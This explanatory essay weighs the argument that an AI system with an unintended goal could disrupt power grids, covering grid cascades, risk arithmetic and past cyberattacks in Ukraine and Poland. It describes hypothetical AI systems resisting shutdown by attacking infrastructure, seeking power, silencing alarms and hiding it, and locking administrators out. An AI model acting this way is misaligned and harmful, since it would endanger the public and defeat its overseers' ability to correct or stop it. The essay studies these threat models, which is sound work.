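# Could an AI system pursuing a harmful goal disrupt critical infrastructure? The tail-risk argument and the evidence

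## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI system could develop a goal nobody wanted it to have and, in pursuing it, disrupt a power grid, a water system or another service that a society depends on. They think this risk should be taken seriously even if such an event is unlikely, because the damage could be so large.

The claim is mostly about AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent might spend hours logging in to a server, reading files, writing and running a program, checking the result and trying again. Critics reply that such systems lack the skill, the access or the time to bring down a power grid, and that people would notice and stop them. Most of this dispute is about facts, but part of it comes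 from people using the same words for different things.

Here, an AI system "pursues a goal" if its actions keep tending towards some outcome and adjust when something gets in the way. This definition doesn't imply that the system has an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, likewise defines the abilities it lists, such as deception, by a system's outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

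### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, communications and health care. The other services depend on electricity. In a power cut, pumps, phone masts and hospital equipment stop once their backup supplies run out.

A company that provides such a service uses office computers to handle email, bills and customer records. It also uses operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. They open valves, start pumps and switch power lines on and off. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that all critical infrastructures contain OT.

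The two kinds differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to break in, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares them. Office systems manage data, and the worst usual result of a failure is a delay to business, whereas OT controls the physical world, so a failure can injure people or wreck machinery. Staff can reboot an office computer, but rebooting a controller may interrupt a process that has to keep running. Office computers last three to five years and get security updates promptly, while OT often lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes more than 20, and its owners may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update. Some OT runs on operating systems that their makers no longer support, and some lacks encryption or even passwords.

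That makes OT an easy target in one respect, but the same guide also describes obstacles. Much OT uses proprietary equipment and communication methods, and the networks can be complex enough to need specialist control engineers. An intruder who gets into a controller still has to know what the pump or breaker at the other end does. The intruder also has to reach the controller, and companies have traditionally kept OT apart from the office network, in some cases with no connection at all (an "air gap"). NIST warns that this protection is no longer enough, because companies increasingly connect the two. Still, breaking into a utility's office network is different from taking control of its equipment, and news reports of a "hacked power company" often leave unclear which one happened.

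### How a power grid balances, fails and restarts

A power grid connects power stations to customers through high-voltage lines, which meet at substations. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 outage in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, gives a good, plain account of how a grid works.

Power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because a grid stores very little. Large batteries have eased this constraint somewhat since 2003, but supply and demand must still match at every moment. Operators also cannot send current along a single chosen route, because electricity spreads over every available path, and more of it flows along paths with less resistance. They mainly control the flow on a line by raising or lowering the output of particular power stations.

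Grid operators can tell from the grid's frequency whether it is in balance. Alternating current goes through 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Small changes happen all the time, but large ones make generators vibrate and can damage their turbine blades.

To prevent that, grids have relays, protective devices that disconnect a line, a transformer or a whole power station when the voltage, current or frequency becomes dangerous. If the frequency drops very low, automatic equipment also cuts power to some districts so that the rest can stay on. Engineers call this load shedding.

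Each of these devices protects something, but together they can spread an outage. When a line disconnects, its current shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If one of them was already near its limit, it may overheat, sag into a tree or disconnect as well, and the current shifts again. This is called a cascading failure, in which the loss of some parts overloads others and spreads the outage.

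The fastest part of the 2003 cascade took seconds. Just after 4:10 in the afternoon, a line between Ohio and Pennsylvania disconnected, and Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to draw their power through Michigan and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from 1,000 to 3,700 megawatts and then reversed. Cleveland and Toledo became an "island", a piece of grid with no link to the rest. The island had too little generation, so its frequency fell. Automatic equipment cut about 1,300 megawatts of demand around Cleveland, and several power stations, one of them nuclear, disconnected to prevent damage. Detroit had more generation than it could use. Within seven seconds of the Ohio-Pennsylvania line's failure, relays working as designed had separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, without any operator taking part.

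Cascades can have causes other than overload. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a cascade in Spain and Portugal in which voltage rose and generators disconnected one after another.

The claim about AI is worth examining largely because of cascades, which mean that an attacker could black out most of a grid without reaching every part of it. Grid operators guard against cascades by running the system so that it can lose any one key line or generator and keep working, a rule they call the "N-1 criterion". The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes widespread outages as rare events that can occur when multiple safeguards break down. An attacker would need to defeat several safeguards at once or get lucky with the timing.

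A power station normally needs electricity from the grid to start, so after a blackout operators use a "black start". Certain plants, including hydroelectric plants, can start their generators with no outside power (U.S. Department of Energy, 2019). *Black Start*, from the US energy laboratory NREL, gives the example of a diesel generator that starts from a battery and then provides a signal for other generators to match. According to CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, most utilities start these generators first, build small separate grids, called islands, around them, and then synchronise the islands so that they can be joined. Supply has to match demand in each island throughout, so customers are reconnected in stages.

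How long it takes to restore power depends heavily on what the blackout did to the equipment. A power station that disconnected in time can help with the restart, but a burnt-out transformer has to be repaired or replaced first. We therefore need to ask both whether an AI system could switch equipment off and whether it could damage it, since a blackout that damages equipment is far more costly.

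### Misuse, malfunction and harmful goals

If a transmission line burns out, a city loses power, and investigators find that an AI agent was running that part of the grid, they still don't know what kind of failure it was.

The overload could be misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool for their own harmful aim. Perhaps an intruder instructed the agent to overload the line.

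The disruption could be a malfunction, meaning harm caused by an error or a bad setting, with no harmful aim in the system or its user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives this example but calls it a "mistake". The agent does not know that a power line needs maintenance, sends too much power through it and burns it out.

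Or the agent could have a harmful goal, meaning one that it actually pursues, that its developers and users did not intend, and that leads to harm. Perhaps its training left it with a strong tendency to keep the data centre it runs on supplied with power, so it overloads the line and blocks the operators' commands to reduce the flow.

The damage to the line is the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common, which is why Shah and colleagues sort risks by remedy. Ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, works well against mistakes because there is no adversary. To prevent misuse, developers try to keep dangerous abilities from people who would use them to do harm. If the system itself is the adversary, developers have to train it better and also limit its access and monitor it closely, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust.

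Shah and colleagues point out that the groups overlap, since an AI system with a harmful goal might recruit a criminal to help it. Sources also use the word "malfunction" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places harmful goals under the heading of malfunctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the word for failures with or without a harmful aim, and call those without one "pure malfunctions". The narrow sense, which excludes harmful goals, is more useful for discussing infrastructure, because a grid operator who reads "AI malfunction" will think of a bad sensor reading and not of a system that resists being switched off.

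Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A harmful goal is one form of misalignment, but many others are fairly mild, such as a chatbot flattering its users at the expense of the truth. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent scored on keeping the number of control-room alarms low could do well by silencing them. Whether that is a malfunction or a harmful goal depends on what the agent does when operators turn the alarms back on. If it leaves them on, the problem looks like a badly chosen score. If it finds another way to silence them and hides what it did, "harmful goal" is the better description.

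The claim about infrastructure concerns AI systems that pursue harmful goals, so evidence about misuse and malfunction is relevant only where it also applies to such systems. A human attack on a substation shows how hard it is to switch one off, and much of that difficulty would remain if the attacker were an AI agent. It provides no evidence on whether an AI agent would attempt such an attack. An accidental blackout shows how far a failure can spread once it starts, but not whether an AI system could start one deliberately.

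The term "loss of control" is often used to cover the others. It means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system effectively. Definitions differ on how severe this has to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Stix and colleagues compare this with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that could include a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions.

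Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three grades. "Deviation" is minor and easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The infrastructure disruption scenarios they collected fall in the bounded grade. In one hypothetical case, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually regain control by taking the systems offline. So someone can find the infrastructure claim plausible and still reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

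### The four conditions and the tail

For the feared event to happen, four things must all hold:

1. Harmful goal: the system pursues an aim that nobody intended and that leads it to disrupt infrastructure.
2. Capability: it has the skills to do so.
3. Opportunity: it has the access, permissions and time that it needs.
4. Failure to stop it: neither people nor automatic safeguards halt it before the damage is serious.

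Other writers divide the problem in similar ways. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI models, lists two requirements, strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, divides the problem into means, motive and opportunity in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use three factors, misaligned motive, harmful capability and the evasion of monitoring. They score a model on each and multiply the scores, so a score near zero on any one makes the total low however high the others are.

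The main difference concerns access. METR's definition of opportunity includes whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place, which combines the third and fourth conditions. Separating them is useful for infrastructure because different people are responsible for each. A utility decides in advance what an AI system is allowed to access. Once the system has begun an attempt, whoever is monitoring it at the time has to stop it, and the 2003 blackout shows that they may have little time to do so.

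The conditions depend partly on one another. A more capable system may also be better at gaining access and avoiding detection. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a very advanced system could manipulate people into giving it more permissions. If so, a capable system could create some of its own opportunity, and a utility that has granted it no access cannot assume it will never gain any.

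Different evidence tests each condition. The main evidence on harmful goals comes from experiments that put AI models in situations where they could choose to cause harm. Past attacks on power grids show what capability an attacker needs, and tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence, show how much of that capability AI models have. The AI systems that infrastructure operators install themselves are the best test of opportunity. A public warning that AI agents could take over the internet raises the question of whether anyone could stop them. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is unusual because it happened outside a simulation and is evidence on several conditions at once.

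Someone who doubts that all four will ever hold together may still think the matter deserves attention, because the claim is about a tail risk. A tail risk is an unlikely outcome whose damage is so large that it greatly raises any estimate of expected loss, meaning the damage weighted by its probability. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, though hardly any of them expect one. Defenders of the claim already grant that an AI-caused blackout is improbable, so a critic has to show that the probability is tiny or that the damage would be limited. Defenders, in turn, need some reason to think that the probability is not negligible, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe and call it a tail risk.

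## How the argument runs from an unwanted goal to a blackout

The usual reason for thinking that the probability is not negligible is an argument about goals, which several writers developed over nearly twenty years. Most of them had bigger disasters in mind than a blackout. Applied to infrastructure, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training can leave an AI system with a goal that nobody intended.
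2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources.
3. In some situations, a system would get closer to its goal by taking power or resources against people's wishes than by cooperating with them.
4. A system can do enormous damage without being able to take over the world.
5. Disrupting infrastructure is one way to do such damage, and people might not prevent it in time.

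So an AI system could cause a large blackout because of a goal nobody gave it. Premises 1 to 3 are about the harmful goal, premise 4 is about capability, and premise 5 covers both opportunity and the failure to stop the system. Even if all five are true, they show only that such a blackout is possible, not how likely it is.

### The premises and their authors

Premise 1 starts from how developers train AI models. They reward some outputs more than others, rather than writing in a goal, and they can only partly predict the tendencies that result. In a 2024 position paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what the human mind can), if trained like today's most capable models, could learn to deceive its developers for a higher reward and could learn misaligned goals that it keeps pursuing in situations unlike its training.

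*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes two ways a "rogue AI" could end up with a harmful goal. One is proxy gaming, in which a system pushes a flawed objective to an extreme, much like reward hacking. The other is goal drift, in which a system's goals change as its surroundings change, similar to how people take up and drop goals over their lives.

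Omohundro (2008) made the case for premise 2 in *The basic AI drives*, arguing that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would tend to protect itself from harm, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. Even without a survival instinct, a system whose only aim is to forecast the weather would have reason to stay on, because it can't forecast while it is off, and to acquire more computers, because they could improve its forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea "instrumental convergence" and brought it to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, which are useful as means to each of them. Omohundro wrote that the tendencies appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for developers to train against them.

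Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Power may well be useful for most goals without AI systems seeking so much of it that people lose control of their future. This objection applies less to the infrastructure claim, because a system could black out a region while seeking far less power than it would need to disempower humanity. But defenders of the claim still need some reason to think that a system would act on a useful subgoal when that means attacking something people depend on.

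Whether it would depends partly on its alternatives, which brings in premise 3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has studied when seeking power becomes rational for an AI system. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, credits him with a distinction between "easy" power-seeking, where a plan is highly likely to succeed if the system tries it, and the "non-easy" kind. A superintelligent system might find everything easy. A system that could do no more than break into a few utilities would have to weigh its chances, and the comparison looks like this:

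p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, S and F are how much of its goal the system achieves if the attempt succeeds or fails, and B is how much it achieves by cooperating. Suppose success would give it everything and failure nothing. If cooperating would get it 60% of the way to its goal, the attempt makes sense only when p is above 60%. If its developers are about to replace it with a newer model, so that cooperating would get it only 5% of the way, a 6% chance of success is enough.

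Weak systems might therefore attack too. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes such a case, called "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many organisations build AI systems that are not yet very capable. Each system calculates that a stronger rival may act first and that waiting would worsen its own poor odds, so it turns on its makers. Some of these systems do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

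Sotala is also the main source for premise 4. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether an AI system could gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. Sotala proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. To reach it, a system would need only certain "crucial capabilities", such as skill at cyberwarfare, and could be mediocre at everything else. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala adds that these capabilities could emerge well before superintelligence. Nearly all blackouts would cause far fewer than ten million deaths, so the threshold for the infrastructure claim is lower still.

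Only premise 5 mentions infrastructure. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt imagines how an AI system might come to attack it. His system, from around 2030, has superhuman hacking skills and human-level planning, and its training has taught it to look up information. A user sets it to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The model bases each output on its earlier ones, so the longer it collects facts, the more likely it is to continue, until this tendency outweighs its safety training. To collect faster, it breaks into other computers and runs thousands of copies of itself. It then works out that people will notice and shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to stop them.

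Steinhardt considers the story too specific to be likely, but gives a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" is possible, assuming a system that capable exists. Some computer engineers he consulted doubted that the system would run on a scattered network of hijacked home computers, because they expected a large AI model to run about a thousand times less efficiently there than on specialised chips. They thought it more plausible that the system would break into data centres.

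Even people who worry a great deal about AI tend to think first of human attackers when they discuss infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses cyberattacks on infrastructure as a form of terrorism. It also mentions that another state might build an AI cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure, and it treats loss of control as a separate threat.

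### Four reasons to disrupt infrastructure

It is still unclear why a system with an unrelated goal, such as collecting facts about physics, would interfere with a power grid. At least four reasons are possible, and they require very different amounts of planning.

An AI system might cause a blackout as a side effect of pursuing another goal. An agent that controls thousands of machines that use a lot of power could switch them all on or off at once and upset the balance between electricity supply and demand. Steinhardt gives a more dramatic example, in which a government uses an AI system for a cyberattack on one target. The system makes smaller copies of itself to run on the computers it breaks into, and some copies lose the restriction to that target. Those copies spread best, infect a large share of the world's computers and phones, and bring down the digital infrastructure, although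 they aim only to copy themselves. In such cases, making an attack pointless can't deter the system, because it isn't trying to attack the infrastructure.

The system might also break into a grid operator or utility to get electricity or computing power. This seems a weak reason to cause a blackout, because a system that needs electricity has to keep the grid running, and a data centre full of AI chips would be a better source of computing power than a substation. The system could still cause a shortage by diverting power from other customers, or accidentally damage a utility's equipment while using its computers.

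In Steinhardt's physics story, the system attacks the grid to avoid being shut down. People without electricity and phones would find it harder to work out what was happening and agree on a response. A system with access to the grid could also threaten a blackout unless people leave it alone.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, gives some reason to doubt that a blackout would protect the system. Steckler commanded a company in the US military and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. By his account, AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate military equipment by hand and most of it has no internet connection. A system that blacked out a country to save itself would face an angry government whose armed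 forces still worked and could drive to the data centre, so a blackout would be a poor way to avoid shutdown unless the system could run somewhere that nobody knew about.

But a poor plan can still do a lot of damage, as Taylor argues in a November 2026 article. Most stories about AI seeking power assume that the system is rational and waits until it has at least a plausible chance of success. Taylor thinks the danger could come earlier, from systems that are good at the individual steps of a plan but bad at judging whether the plan makes sense.

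Taylor's argument has two parts. The first is that a model could tend to seek power even when power doesn't help it with anything. This tendency might come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If a model often earned rewards in training after it gained wider access, it might keep seeking access even when it has no use for it. The tendency might also come from what researchers call persona selection. A model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, training makes one of them dominant, and that character might seek power.

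The other part concerns uneven, or "jagged", abilities. Models do especially well at clearly defined tasks whose results a computer can check. Hacking is one such task, since a login either works or fails. It is much harder to check whether a break-in contributes to a larger plan, and models are worse at judging this. If both parts hold, a model could competently carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success. For example, it might break into a utility and cut a city's power to force a government to give it legal rights. The government would refuse, engineers would restart the grid, and the developer would shut the model down, but the city would still have lost power for a while.

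If Taylor is right, the comparison in premise 3 gives less protection than it seems to. A system that misjudges p, or never calculates it, can attack when a rational system would wait. Taylor expects a "window of vulnerability" before AI systems become good enough planners to be dangerous in the usual way. Taylor therefore recommends more work on "option control", limiting what a system can do instead of relying on what it is inclined to do.

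Taylor's argument is weakest, at least for power grids, in assuming that a model could have the skills for an attack without good open-ended judgement. Operating a utility's equipment takes specialist knowledge, and starting a cascade means predicting how a whole network will respond. That looks more like the judgement Taylor expects models to lack than like guessing a password. A model with poor judgement might get into a utility's systems and then achieve very little, or it might do something drastic by luck. The argument is therefore more convincing for crude, short disruptions than for a carefully planned regional blackout.

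### The objection that AI needs electricity too

An AI system that blacks out the region around its data centre will stop running when the backup generators run out of fuel. In the longer run it would also need people to repair its hardware and make new chips, and they need electricity too. Premise 2 therefore seems to count against premise 5, because a system that benefits from staying on and having plenty of resources has a good reason to look after the grid.

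This objection is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on where the system is, how long it needs to run and how well it plans. An AI system in one country doesn't need another country's grid, at least for a while, and a system with copies in many places can keep running if it loses a few. The system might need the disruption to last only a few hours, which backup generators can cover. Some goals have an end point, and a system that has almost reached its goal loses little by switching itself off.

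A careful system would still have to account for cascading failures, because it could not be sure a blackout would stay where it was useful. The objection also makes a threatened blackout less effective as leverage, because people have less reason to believe a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out.

The objection works best against a capable, far-sighted system that plans a long blackout across a wide area. Such blackouts would do the most damage, so the objection should lower estimates of the damage as well as the probability. It doesn't apply to blackouts that are side effects, because the system isn't considering the consequences of a blackout, and it hardly applies to a system with poor judgement, which might cut off its own power by mistake.

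### The expected loss

The four conditions give a simple formula for the size of the risk. Write G for a harmful goal, C for capability, O for opportunity, F for a failure to stop the system and D for the damage in dollars. Then:

Expected loss = P(G) × P(C | G) × P(O | G, C) × P(F | G, C, O) × D

The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | G) is the probability that a system has the skills to disrupt infrastructure, given that it has a harmful goal. In each later probability, all the earlier conditions are taken as given. The probabilities need to refer to a fixed period, such as the next ten years.

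The following numbers are invented only to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probability that some AI system develops a goal that leads it to attack a grid is 0.2. Suppose the probabilities of the remaining steps, each given the steps before it, are 0.3 that the system has the skills, 0.1 that it gets the access and time, and 0.1 that nobody stops it. The probability of all four is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, far more than a few hours without power would cost, the expected loss is 0.0006 × $100 billion = $60 million.

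Doubling every factor, to 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, raises the probability to 0.0096 and the expected loss to $960 million, sixteen times as much. Someone could easily defend either set of guesses.

The damage is also uncertain. If the original probabilities hold but a successful attack has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion, the average damage is 0.99 × $100 billion + 0.01 × $10 trillion = $199 billion, and the expected loss is about $119 million. This tail outcome roughly doubles the expected loss, although it has only a 1% chance of happening even after an attack succeeds.

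| Invented inputs | Probability that all four conditions hold | Average damage if they do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0006 | $100 billion | $60 million |
| Every factor doubled | 0.0096 | $100 billion | $960 million |
| Original factors, with a 1% chance of $10 trillion | 0.0006 | $199 billion | $119 million |

The formula is useful even to someone who distrusts the numbers, because the factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected loss. A utility can't influence how developers train their models, but it can halve the risk to its own customers by halving the chance that an AI system gets access to its controllers. With the first set of numbers, doing this at all the utilities concerned would be worth up to $30 million.

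### Can anyone trust such a calculation?

Sceptics often point out that a long chain of unlikely steps is very unlikely as a whole. Steckler makes this argument about a military takeover by AI. No single obstacle is insurmountable, he writes, but the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything falling into place makes the worst cases improbable. Defeating an army, though, would take many more steps than causing a blackout. Steckler accepts that badly controlled AI is already a large-scale threat well short of takeover, and thinks safety advocates would persuade more officials by concentrating on that.

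Chains of estimates are unreliable because they can yield almost any number. If every guess in the $60 million example is three times too high, the true figure is about $740,000; if every guess is three times too low, it is about $4.9 billion. The number of steps also matters. Suppose a critic splits opportunity into five steps: finding a suitable utility, entering its office network, crossing to the OT, getting the right permissions and keeping them long enough. The probability of completing all five is 3% if each has a 50% chance and 33% if each has an 80% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether 50% or 80% is right for any of the steps, yet the choice changes the answer tenfold.

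Sotala replies that arguments of this kind usually follow a single story, whereas disaster could come about in many ways. A system might escape from its developers, but they might also release it on purpose, because of commercial pressure, trust or desperation. It might even gain control while officially only giving advice. If its advice has always been right, no employee will want to risk their job by ignoring it, which is easy to imagine in a grid control room. The probabilities of separate routes add up (minus any overlap), so showing that one story is far-fetched doesn't show that the risk is small. A good estimate of "opportunity" has to include every route to it. Listing many routes isn't enough to establish a serious risk, though, because ten negligible probabilities still add up to very little.

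Another common mistake is to treat the factors as independent. Each probability in the formula assumes that the earlier conditions hold, but people tend to forget this when they fill in the numbers. Suppose one in ten harmful and capable systems is very good at deceiving people. Those systems always talk their way into a utility and always hide what they do there, while the other nine in ten always fail at both. On average, a system then has a 0.1 chance of getting in and a 0.1 chance of going unnoticed. The chance of both is also 0.1, because the systems that get in are the same ones that go unnoticed. Multiplying the two averages would wrongly give 0.01. Correcting that error would raise the $60 million to $600 million.

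Dependence can also lower the risk. Utilities may refuse access to the models that look most capable of harm, and a failed attack on one utility would alert all the others. Dependence also matters when there are many AI systems. If a hundred unrelated systems each had a 0.0006 chance of causing a blackout, the chance that at least one would cause one is nearly 6%. If they were all copies of one model, with the same training and safeguards, the chance might be hardly higher than for a single system, but if one copy did attack, many might.

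The last objection is to using expected loss at all. If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, the most extreme scenario always takes priority, however implausible it is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return many times the money the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

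Something similar could happen with the $10 trillion tail. At a probability of 1%, it added $100 billion to the average damage. A 0.01% chance of $1,000 trillion would add just as much, and nobody has the evidence to tell such small probabilities apart. But no blackout could plausibly cost $1,000 trillion, which is several times what the whole world produces in a year. A mugger can promise any amount, but the damage from a blackout is limited by the number of customers and transformers on the grid, and engineers can estimate what losing them would cost. If defenders of the argument count human extinction as part of the damage, this limit no longer applies and the objection becomes serious.

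The other difference from the mugging is that the probability need not be absurdly small. A 0.0006 chance over ten years is about one in 17,000 a year, and engineers design some large dams to survive a flood expected only once in 10,000 years. But hydrologists base their estimates on river records and the physics of storms, and nobody has a record of AI-caused blackouts to count.

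## What grid attacks have done and what a $100 billion attack would take

The closest available evidence is the few blackouts that human hackers have caused. The two best-documented were in Ukraine, and customers had power again within hours each time.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a US OT security programme. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the attack to a Russian military cyberwarfare unit that security researchers call Sandworm.

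The attackers of Ukraine's grid had prepared for about six months. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's account of a study by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes months of undetected reconnaissance followed by a series of attacks within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. Grid operators restored power by switching to manual control, but they had to work under constraints for a long time afterwards, so the disruption lasted longer than the outage.

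A year later, on 17 December 2016, Sandworm blacked out about a fifth of Kyiv. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes this as the first known blackout caused by malicious software designed to attack a power grid autonomously. In 2015 people had operated the breakers remotely, but this time a program called Industroyer located its target equipment and opened the breakers itself. According to a timeline in course notes from LMU (2026), the breakers opened around midnight and staff began restoring power by hand at about one o'clock. Public accounts give less detail about how long the attackers prepared this time, but building Industroyer to communicate with grid equipment in four ways must have taken a lot of work.

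Industroyer shows that an attack can run without a person at the controls and still be quite limited. One part of the program was meant to disable protective relays, so that staff might damage equipment when they restored power. It failed because of errors in how it communicated with the relays. Industroyer could only do what its makers had planned, whereas a person watching or a capable AI agent might have noticed the failure and tried something else.

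### Poland, December 2025

Nine years later, an attack in Poland hit many more sites but caused no blackouts. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, the attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity response teams, compares the attack to arson because its only purpose was destruction.

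At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access that they might have been able to interrupt production as well. Even losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

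Intruders were in the large heat and power plant's network between March and July, and again late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people both times. The later intruders launched a program to erase the data on the plant's computers, but security software blocked it.

The attackers did more at a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described this attack in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that both sites used. They began exploring on 18 December and 11 days later stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. While the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and restoring their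 programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company at first blamed its contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska points to a group it calls Static Tundra, because the attack came through much the same hijacked servers and routers that this group uses. Analysts link Static Tundra to Russia's security service, the FSB, but the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska saw some resemblance to Sandworm's tools but considered it too weak to settle the question.

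| Attack | Preparation | Likely attacker | Effect on customers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About six months | Sandworm (Russian military) | About 225,000 without power for several hours | Operators switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Unclear | Sandworm | A fifth of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Staff closed breakers by hand |
| Poland, 2025 | 11 days at one plant, perhaps nine months at another | A Russian group, but analysts disagree which | No loss of power or heat | Staff reset controllers and reloaded backups |

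The number of sites is the most worrying part of the Polish case. The attackers could hit 30 of them in one morning partly because the sites were so alike. Many used the same models of equipment with the factory passwords unchanged, and companies in the industry often reuse one password across several sites. The attackers had also automated some of the destruction, though crudely. If their program failed on one device, it skipped the remaining devices in that part of the network. At the smaller plant, they couldn't reach some of the motor controls, probably because their reconnaissance had missed how those controls were set up.

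AI seems to have had a very small part in the attack. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of one script, which erased files at the manufacturer. The attackers did not need AI to reach 30 energy sites, and there is no evidence that it helped them understand the equipment there.

In August 2026 the British press reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days (Ynet, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, 2026, citing The Telegraph). CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) adds that hackers with similar links are thought to have targeted water systems in a dozen US states in the same month. The plant was down for far longer than either Ukrainian blackout lasted, but officials said the wider grid was never in danger, as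 one would expect under the N-1 criterion when such a small plant stops.

### Why there have been so few attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physically damaging infrastructure takes so much skill that perhaps only states can do it, and that states rarely try because it would be an act of war and the victim could respond with its full military force. To the extent that fear of retaliation explains why there have been few grid attacks, the record is a poor guide to what an attacker without that fear could do.

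Ukraine is a partial test, because Russia has been fighting a full-scale war there since 2022 and has little further retaliation to fear from Ukraine. Russian hackers tried to disrupt communications and energy at the start of the invasion, but Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that these attacks were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Missiles and drones did far more harm. By late 2022 they had brought the grid close to collapse, mostly by hitting substations and large transformers that are hard to replace.

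In December 2026, Russian hackers took down the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Residents relied on the website to cope with long outages, but the outages themselves came from Russian strikes.

Fear of retaliation therefore can't be the whole explanation. But an army that can fire a missile at a substation has less reason to spend six months hacking into it, so Ukraine doesn't show the most that hackers could do. Bahrami and colleagues also mention that Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela, which they count as a well-timed cyber operation. In every case they found where hacking helped on the battlefield, the attacker was much stronger than its target and still relied mainly on soldiers.

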